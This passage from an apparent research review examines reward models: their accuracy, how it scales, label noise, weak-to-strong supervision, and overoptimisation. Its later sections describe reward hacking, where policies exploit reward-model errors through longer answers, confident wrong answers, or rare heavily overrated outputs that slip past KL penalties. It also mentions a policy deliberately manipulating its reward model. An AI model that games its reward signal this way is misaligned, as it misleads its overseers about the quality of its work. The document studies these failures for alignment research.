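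Having the judge compare answers, rather than score each one, helped most where the criteria were vague. On one set of story prompts, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original when the judge compared stories, but only 55.7% when it scored each story. A criterion for health questions might be whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, which is much easier to check. On those questions, the trained model improved on the original by 14.6% with comparisons and 13.4% with scores.

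These results show that a model's judgement can improve its writing even when no exact check exists. But any judge slightly better than chance will produce a positive gap if the answers vary in quality. A positive gap therefore doesn't mean that judging was easier to learn than writing, or that the judge is accurate enough for a particular use.

### How good an approximate judge must be

The central point about search also applies to human preferences, since someone who is shown a good story or plan doesn't have to find it. Motwani and colleagues note that any judge can serve as a generator by testing one candidate after another. With an exact check, everything that passes is a solution, so searching for longer can only help. But a human judge or a reward model is only approximate, so the candidate it rates highest may be a good answer or a bad one that it overrates.

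A judge needs to be more accurate when good answers are rarer. Suppose a judge accepts every good plan and one in every 10,000 bad plans. If one plan in ten is good, more than 99.9% of the plans it accepts will be good. If only one in a million is good, then out of a million plans it will accept that one and about 100 bad ones, so about 99% of the accepted plans will be bad.

The harder it is to find a good answer, the more accurate the judge has to be. This complicates Millidge's argument that the difficulty of generation is a reason for optimism because it leaves judging as the easier task. A Hamiltonian cycle checker is accurate enough because it never makes a mistake, but no reward model trained on human choices is nearly that accurate.

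Even an exact check may cover only part of what people want. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want theorems that are interesting. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in an abstract model of learning, that a perfect checker can't show a learner which correct statements are valuable. If two accounts of what is valuable agree about which statements are correct, the checker gives the same answers under both. The learner can tell them apart only from the examples of valuable work it sees.

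Human preferences would then have to be simple enough to learn from examples. Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the success of reward models applies only when the reward is simpler than the policy, and the reward models' advantage vanished when the reward depended on a detailed reference text. "Accurate, brief and covers the main points" is probably a simple standard for a network that already understands language. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes the opposite case, a standard that contains an entire human morality. Pretraining may supply most of that content, as Leike and Barnett think, leaving little to learn from comparisons. But comparisons of short summaries don't include most of the choices on which a simple standard and a full account of human values would disagree, so success at summarising can't show which one a reward model has learned.

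## How accuracy changes with scale, new data and weaker supervisors

A reward model that needs to learn only a simple standard should need little data and soon stop improving. Wang and colleagues looked for that point by training reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. They measured each model's average loss on 12 outside test sets during training. Whether more data helped depended on the kind of judgement the test set required.

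### Flaws, facts and tastes

Three of the test sets pair a sound answer with a deliberately spoiled one, which might contain a factual error or drift from the question. Loss on these sets fell as a power law at every model size, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. Loss keeps falling under a power law, but each further cut takes much more data. If each doubling cuts the loss by 5%, for example, halving the loss takes about 12,000 times as much data.

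Six test sets have definite right answers in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on some of the harder ones. Only the largest model improved on all six. A reward model that can't follow a proof can't learn from votes whether the proof is valid, so learning what people prefer in these cases seems to depend on capability.

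In the other three test sets, Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators, or GPT-4 following written guidelines chose between responses to open-ended requests. More training data did not lower the loss on these sets at any model size, and sometimes raised it. The largest model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Perhaps these preferences are so easy to learn that a medium-sized model soon learns them fully, or perhaps training on Stack Exchange votes teaches the model something else.

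Wang and colleagues suspect that the votes and the test labels reward partly different things, and they tested this for style. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, and reward models exaggerate this tendency at first. Early in training, a model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose slowly on the pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and stayed about the same on the others. Larger models with more data relied less on length. If the test labels favour length, a model that learns to rely less on it will appear to get worse.

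The team therefore corrected for length, lists, headings and bold text. This changed the results little for the trained annotators, who had worked under strict quality control, but a lot for Arena users and GPT-4. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices, where it was still slightly behind. Style may therefore explain why model size had seemed not to matter. Training on millions of extra pairs still didn't help after the correction, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

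A higher loss doesn't always mean worse rankings. Suppose raters split 65 to 35 over a pair. A score gap of 0.62 matches that split and gives an average loss of 0.65. A gap of 2 ranks the two answers the same way but raises the average loss to 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 from scoring both answers equally. A model that grows too confident can therefore seem to get worse even when its rankings haven't changed. But the team's correction also rescaled the scores, which removes simple overconfidence, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

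### How disagreement hides progress

Rater disagreement limits the accuracy that a test can show, as it did for InstructGPT. It also makes good and mediocre reward models look alike. Suppose that each test label is one person's choice, and that a share e of these choices goes against the majority. If a reward model agrees with the majority on a share a of the pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to who dissents, then

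measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

| Labels that go against the majority | Highest possible accuracy | Measured accuracy if a = 85% | Measured accuracy if a = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| 35% | 65% | 60.5% | 63.5% |

In the last row, a reward model that makes a third as many mistakes gains only three points. A reward model could therefore learn a good deal while its curve on a test of subjective preferences stays flat.

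Test sets differ greatly in how much disagreement they contain. For *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), a student checked samples from seven of the paper's datasets. The student agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% on a dataset where the task is to pick which of two forum comments received more upvotes. A reward model that scored 65% would be poor on most of these datasets but might be excellent on the upvote dataset.

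Some disagreement is predictable because people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. No model reached 76% accuracy in any of three subject areas, and larger models weren't reliably better. An oracle came close to 100%, so inconsistent labels don't explain the models' errors. A reward model that gives an answer the same score whoever is asking can't use these differences between people, so they act as noise.

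### More careful labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, blame the labels for much of the slow progress in reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of labels using search engines, code execution and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the result, found new pairs resembling the ones the model got wrong, and repeated the cycle eight times. Finally, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human labelling.

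In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the team's starting model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks. The flat curve that Wang and colleagues found for subjective preferences may therefore be due more to the data than to preferences themselves.

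Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points. Human checking helped much more, depending on what the annotators had to work with. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. Those who also had guidelines for each case and access to outside tools raised it to 74.2.

The results also show how easily someone could mistake a plateau for the highest accuracy possible. The existing reward models and language-model judges that Liu and colleagues tested agreed with Chatbot Arena users between 59% and 68% of the time, while their best model agreed 79.8% of the time. The highest possible accuracy must be at least that, unless the training data, drawn from more than 40 public sources, included close copies of the test pairs.

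Accuracy also depended on the pretrained network. Two of the team's reward models had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same 26 million pairs, but the one built on Llama 3.1 agreed with Arena users 77.3% of the time and the one built on Qwen3 70.6%. A measure of difficulty based only on the number of parameters and comparisons would miss this difference of nearly seven points.

### Reasoning before judging

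Even with better labels, a conventional reward model still reads an answer once and produces a number. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to reason in writing before giving a verdict. For an open-ended request, the model writes weighted criteria and compares the two answers against them. For a mathematics or programming problem, it first works out its own solution. Training started with about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models and continued with reinforcement learning, which gave +1 when the verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

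At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for a model trained on the full dataset to give only the verdict. Larger models gained more from the training, and accuracy rose as the team allowed longer reasoning. The best version chose correctly on 91.8% of the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, up from a previous best of 73%.

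A reward model built on a better reasoner becomes a better judge, which supports the hope that alignment will keep pace with capability. But it weakens the argument that judging is the easier task, because judging is no easier than solving if the model has to solve the problem before it can mark the answers. On this kind of question, preference learning improves with capability and has no obvious way to get ahead of it.

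Written reasons also make errors easier to find, because they contain claims a reader can check and a score alone does not. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone preferred a tidy list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and rejected that list, partly because it included vision loss, which RM-R1 called untypical of the disease. Chen and colleagues count this as a success, and the verdict may be right, but the objection to vision loss is doubtful because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

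### What the benchmarks measure

The original RewardBench is no longer much use for telling strong reward models apart. Several scored above 95% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Among 31 open models, a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench didn't reliably go with better results on newer tests. One older model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately from content, it picked the better answer 88.9% of the time when that answer was also the more elaborate one, but only 42.1% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, when the worse answer was more elaborate.

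This weakness can be fixed. The best model from Liu and colleagues scored 97.6% and 93.5% on the same two kinds of pair, using an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and better data. So training on human choices doesn't inevitably produce a preference for elaborate style, although reward models seem to learn that preference first.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. It has 1,865 cases, and in most of them the model must pick the one good answer among four, so guessing gets 25% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, according to a conference summary of the same work under the title *RewardEval*. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, their own model had the highest average, 86.5%, and the best earlier model had 82.1%. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the original *RewardBench* as saturated but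 *RewardBench 2*, with 188 models tested, as still unsaturated.

Scores vary widely around the average. The leading model scored 97.3% on safety but 67.8% on whether an answer follows precise instructions, such as a ban on a particular word. A few lines of code could check many such instructions, and people rarely disagree about whether an answer follows them. The low score therefore reflects a limit of the reward model rather than vagueness in what people want.

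### What a mathematics forum teaches

All these models learned from one collection of choices and then judged others, so some of what they learned must transfer. The most surprising example is a 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 pairs taken only from Stack Exchange's mathematics board. It agreed with Chatbot Arena users 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from the whole site. The mathematics model scored slightly lower on the original RewardBench (83.3% against 84.4%) and higher on RM-Bench (75.0% against 72.5%). Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences can transfer between domains.

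A modest explanation for this is that models may learn a generic sense of quality from the votes. A good answer on a mathematics forum, like a good recipe, is relevant, accurate, complete and easy to follow. A model could learn to recognise these qualities without learning whether it is right to tell a comforting lie. A stronger interpretation is that people share values that show up even in their votes on algebra.

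The results for other sites favour the modest explanation. Models trained on Quora and Reddit agreed with Arena users 60.2% and 55.1% of the time. Reddit's users argue about relationships, politics and money, so their votes should reflect values more than votes on algebra do. If shared values transferred, the Reddit model should have agreed with Arena users more often than the mathematics model did, but its agreement rate was nearly eight percentage points lower. Careful voting about quality seems to have mattered more than the subject. But Reddit votes are also noisier in other ways, so the comparison isn't decisive.

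Not all mathematical data has this effect. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics failed on general requests, perhaps because one clear difference, such as whether the solution was correct, was enough to separate their training answers. Forum votes reflect correctness, clarity and completeness, which also matter in answers to general requests.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using pairs of answers that are equally clear and accurate but prioritize different values, such as kindness or frankness. Knowledge of shared values would help predict which answer people choose, but a generic sense of quality would not.

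### Obedience and familiar text

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues had already run a similar test of whether reward models judge how well an answer follows an instruction or how much it sounds like a good answer. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training a reward model and another for testing it. Some shifts were large changes in subject or difficulty. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge Python programs chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, and training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

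Other shifts were designed to mislead the reward model. In one, the instruction forbids something but offers the model $100 for doing it anyway. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward model often scored the disobedient answer higher. Reward models also favoured accurate answers when the user had explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

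Before any reward training, a language model can rank two answers by the probability it assigns to their text. The trained reward models matched that ranking on 70% of the test pairs, but matched the correct labels on only 66%. They were better at predicting which answer looked more like internet text than which one followed the instruction. As in the bakery problem, ordinary training data doesn't distinguish the two standards, because the answer that follows the instruction is usually also the more familiar-looking one.

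Clymer and colleagues didn't establish why the reward models settled on the familiar standard. If the models had learned to use probability as a shortcut, they should have relied on it most after training on data where it worked best, but the results showed this pattern only weakly. The paper suggests instead that networks more easily learn features that are common in the pretraining text, but it calls the evidence for this weak. Larger models did better on the big jumps but not, on average, on the traps.

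These models were small by today's standards, and the team designed the traps to make them fail, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the study shows that a model can reach 84% accuracy on a distant subject and still have learned the wrong rule. The same caution applies to the accuracy measured on the mathematics forum.

### Learning from a weaker judge

So far the labels have come from raters who could mostly tell which answer was better. That will be less true as AI systems produce work that people struggle to assess. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues simulated this with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the larger model, or student, outperforms its supervisor.

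The paper's main measure is the performance gap recovered, which compares the student with a ceiling, a model of the student's size trained on correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%. A student at 65% has recovered half of the gap, and one at 61% has recovered a tenth. A student that copies all of its supervisor's mistakes recovers none of it.

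On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on how much larger they were than their supervisors. Results were worst on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller.

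The low figure for preferences counts against the optimistic case. If language models already know human preferences in detail, as Leike argued, rough labels should be enough to show them which part of that knowledge to use. That roughly happened on the language tasks, but not with preferences. Random disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low figure, because under the formula for measured accuracy above, it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the tasks as an open question. One possible explanation is that the comparisons reflected OpenAI's instructions to its raters, which a model couldn't have learned from the internet.

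Methods that improved recovery on other tasks did little for preferences. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped with chess but not with preferences. Training the student first on the text of the answers, without telling it which ones people had preferred, raised recovery on preferences by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best point brought recovery to between 30% and 40%, but finding that point requires the correct labels, which nobody would have in practice.

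The analogy with human supervision is also imperfect, in ways that probably make the results look too good. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than a smaller model's mistakes. Its training text also already contained human-level answers to many of the tasks, but no text contains superhuman answers.

### When the test comes from another dataset

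Burns and colleagues tested each student on data similar to its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested students on other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on half of one dataset, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a larger model only on those new labels. They then tested the larger model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind.

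The table shows the accuracy of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. All except those in the last row learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large, on the supervisor's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large, on the supervisor's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
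| Large, on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large, on the tested dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The large model trained on the supervisor's labels was more accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but hardly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, although both datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness. Weak labels were only a small part of the problem. A model of the same size trained on HelpSteer3's own labels reached 79% on HelpSteer3 and 61% on Anthropic Helpful, 12 points less than a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself.

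But the datasets differ in almost every other respect. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are on average seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Le and colleagues can't say which of these differences causes the loss in accuracy. Some of the loss may come from raters having different standards for a helpful answer, rather than from a failure of learning. No single score can fit two conflicting standards, so a reward model that learned one group's standard perfectly would still lose accuracy on the other group's labels. Having both groups label the same pairs would show how much of the loss comes from their disagreement.

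#### What anchoring adds

Le and colleagues propose a remedy called anchoring, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's internal states, as it reads an answer, move away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. They reason that pretraining has already produced features useful for judging many kinds of answers, and that training on one dataset can overwrite them with features that work only on that dataset. The penalty has to be light, because a heavy one stops the model from learning the preferences. Anchoring added about 14% to the training time in one typical run.

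In the table, anchoring raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54% to 61%, but the average gain was smaller. On unfamiliar datasets, students trained in the ordinary way scored an average of 6.4 points below large models trained on those datasets' own labels. About 5.2 of those points were lost in moving between datasets, since models trained on the source dataset's own labels lost them too. The other 1.2 came from the weak labels, and anchoring reduced that part to 0.2. An anchored student therefore transfers about as well as a model trained on the source dataset's own labels, but most of the loss remains.

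Larger models don't always score higher. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the small supervisor scored 59.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while the anchored student scored 56.8%. Even a large model trained on the original labels scored only 58.4%.

The same experiments show a drawback of the performance gap recovered, which is that a small gap can inflate the percentage. For the Qwen models trained and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling was 71.31%. The anchored student scored 73.80%, so it recovered over 1,000% of a gap of about a quarter of a point. Le and colleagues rely mainly on plain differences in accuracy for this reason.

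The larger network has nearly five times as many parameters, and size matters more for learning preferences than that tiny gap suggests. Across the three helpfulness datasets and both model families, large models trained on a dataset's own labels beat small ones by an average of 2.5 points on that dataset and by 4.5 points on the other two. Tests on familiar data therefore understate the benefit of a larger network. The small reward models in Millidge's argument may have looked adequate partly because developers tested them on data similar to their training data.

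#### Supervisors out of their depth

In Le and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors labelled the kind of data they had been trained on. People overseeing a more capable system will often have to judge material that is both difficult and new to them. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this case, first with images, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. When the supervisor was trained on clear photographs and then labelled distorted ones, the student performed worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

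Their remedy is to use several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with the examples on which they all agree. In most cases the student learned to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any correct labels. The team also tried this on preferences, using supervisors trained on helpfulness that had to judge harmlessness, and report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. But the method needs at least one supervisor that performs well on the new data. It can't help if all of them make the same mistake, as human raters might when an answer is persuasive but wrong.

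### Which kind of ease this is

These results give only limited support to the idea that preferences take fewer resources to learn than capabilities. Preference training uses little data compared with pretraining, and a model with 8 billion parameters can now outscore one with 70 billion. But the number of preference pairs doesn't measure the work that went into each label. Recognising planted flaws and wrong solutions took larger models, more data or explicit reasoning, and the hardest judgements were no easier to learn than the abilities they depended on.

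The evidence is strongest for the claim that reward models are accurate on new cases drawn from the same collection as their training cases. A general sense of quality also seems to transfer well, even from a mathematics forum to a chatbot. A particular group's idea of helpfulness transfers much less well, and many disputes about values are closer to disputes about helpfulness than to judgments of general quality.

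None of these experiments test whether a reward model's scores stay correct on answers from a policy trained to raise those scores. Clymer and colleagues point out that such a policy requires the reward model to generalise well in the worst case, but the accuracies here are averages.

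## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works under optimisation, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If developers draw 1,000 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, its score will average about 4.6 points above the mean. Half of that is error, so the answer's true quality will average 2.3 points above the mean, compared with 3.2 if developers had selected directly by quality.

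Gao and colleagues give the general rule for bell curves. On average, the fraction of a high score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Selecting with a noisier reward model therefore favours error more and quality less. But under this rule quality still rises whenever the score does, so optimising harder never lowers it. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, so the errors of real reward models can't follow this rule.

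They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose the training answers run from 50 to 200 words and the longer ones are usually better. The reward model may learn to prefer longer answers, which works for most answers in that range. But it will then also prefer 2,000 words to 200, and a policy optimised hard enough will write 2,000. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

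### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring the fall with human raters would have taken a huge number of comparisons, so the team replaced them with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, the team could track the true reward throughout. The labels contained no noise or disagreement, so a gap between proxy and gold scores meant the proxy had learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly.

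As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The team described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The number a measures how much optimisation helps at first, and b how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The formulas were fitted to the data and not derived from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

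This example uses invented values to keep the arithmetic simple. For best-of-N, one reward model has a = 1 and b = 0.25, and a more robust one has half the b.

| KL (nats) | Answers drawn (N) | Gold reward, b = 0.25 | Gold reward, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 4 and returns to zero at a KL of 16, where the selected answers are no better than the first one drawn. In general, the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. Halving b therefore doubles the peak gold reward and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. In this example, reaching the new peak requires drawing about 160,000 times as many answers.

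Gold reward falls more slowly, relative to its rise, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

### What made the peak higher

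Larger proxy reward models did better. As they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, b fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

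Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, whether the low loss came from the model's size or its training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it holds, it supports the optimistic case, because the steady gains on ordinary tests would then mean gains in robustness too.

The result for policy size is also encouraging. Millidge conceded that a policy much more powerful than its reward model could exploit it. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. The larger policy gained less, mainly because it started from better answers. The team tested only these two sizes, and they warn that neither policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model. A policy that could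 might not follow the same trend.

The answers show what a reward model's errors look like. One example used a proxy with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the prompt.

| Answers drawn | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
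| 100 | A tornado, described as swirling air and debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 found the right answer, a sponge, but further selection replaced it with confident definitions of things that have holes or spin. A single riddle is much noisier than the averages behind the curves, and in this one the gold score recovers at the end. The answer by then is a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. The gold model also makes errors, which the experiment treats as correct. With human raters, there would be a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want, which the curves don't measure.

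### The same shape elsewhere

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The results followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Smaller models and those with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

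The decline also occurs outside language. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. The title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The team mixed random rewards to create proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to unrelated to it, and collected 30,400 results. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on how the team generated the proxies, so it doesn't predict how often real reward models fail.

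A small example illustrates their geometric explanation. Suppose a policy can write up to 300 words of evidence and encouragement. People value each word of evidence at 2 points and each word of encouragement at 1, but the reward model gives evidence 1 point and encouragement 2. Starting from a blank page, the policy increases its score fastest by adding two words of encouragement for each word of evidence. People like both, so the true reward also rises, reaching 400 points when the page is full. After that, the policy can raise its score only by replacing evidence with encouragement. It ends with 300 words of encouragement, which raises the reward model's score to 600 points but lowers the true reward to 300.

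The reward model never changed, and it correctly rewarded both kinds of words. It did harm only once the policy reached a limit and had to trade one good thing for another. This suggests one reason a rough score can work well for weak optimisation. A reward model only has to identify what is good while an answer can still improve in every respect, but once the policy has to make trade-offs, the model also has to give each good thing the right weight.

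### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a true quality, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant, so p represents how far comparisons made for other prompts carry over. There are M comparisons, between answers that someone picked without knowing their quality or which prompt would come next. If a policy can move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality, its average gain obeys

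gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions. For any positive number t, the gain multiplied by t is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t × (quality − mean)) under the starting policy. For a bell curve that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives σ√(2K).

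The limit on data comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact quality of every answer compared, the policy could at most pick the best of the relevant ones, and the best of n draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of falling back on an average answer.

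Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can nearly reach this ceiling. If developers take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, the gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling for large budgets. Noisy labels make the gain smaller at first but don't change how it grows.

Suppose that p is 0.01 and developers have 300,000 comparisons. The data limit is then log(6,001), or 8.7, and the gain can't exceed √17.4, or about 4.17 standard deviations. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this ceiling by only 12%, to about 4.69. Doubling the original ceiling would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

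The same formula gives the amount of optimisation pressure the data can support. With 300,000 comparisons, K stops mattering above 8.7 nats, or roughly best-of-16,000. Each further nat of useful pressure requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about how much data it takes to learn preferences. The first few thousand comparisons help a great deal, which makes preferences look easy to learn, but the number needed grows exponentially with the optimisation pressure the reward model must withstand.

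In this model the gain levels off but need not fall. A reward model that gave every answer its best estimate from the comparisons would score an unfamiliar answer as average, so optimising against it would never lower the expected quality. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured arise because real networks give high scores to answers they have little evidence about, and are not an inevitable result of limited data. This partly supports Millidge's argument for caution about uncertain outcomes, but the caution has to be built into the score, which ordinary training doesn't do.

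#### Testing the formula

A "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human raters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the team paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to select the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

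The peak reward grew in line with the square root of log M. This fit explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for a fit to √M and 57.1% for a fit to M. It explained 98.9% and 97.2% for the larger proxies, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed a third of the labels. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave almost the same results as best-of-N.

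The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as its square root (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies, which were trained on clean labels. Each fit also had two free constants, so it tested the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling.

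The experiment also differed from real training in several ways. The team didn't train a policy, but only chose among answers from a fixed model. The largest N corresponds to about 8 nats of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning often goes much further. The gold rewards were not quite normally distributed, and the labels didn't come from people. The formula also assumes that developers choose all the comparison pairs in advance. That assumption fails when they collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, which is one of the main remedies for over-optimisation, along with KL budgets and ensembles of reward models.

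### Rare but enormous errors

How badly a policy can go wrong depends on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether a KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, keeps the policy safe when errors are light-tailed and when they are heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors become exponentially rarer as they get larger, while heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly.

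Suppose the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/s³ chance that it overrates an answer by more than s points. The starting model produces an answer overrated by more than 10,000 points once in a trillion attempts. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats. None of the gain in score reflects better quality, and people would hardly notice a difference because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same.

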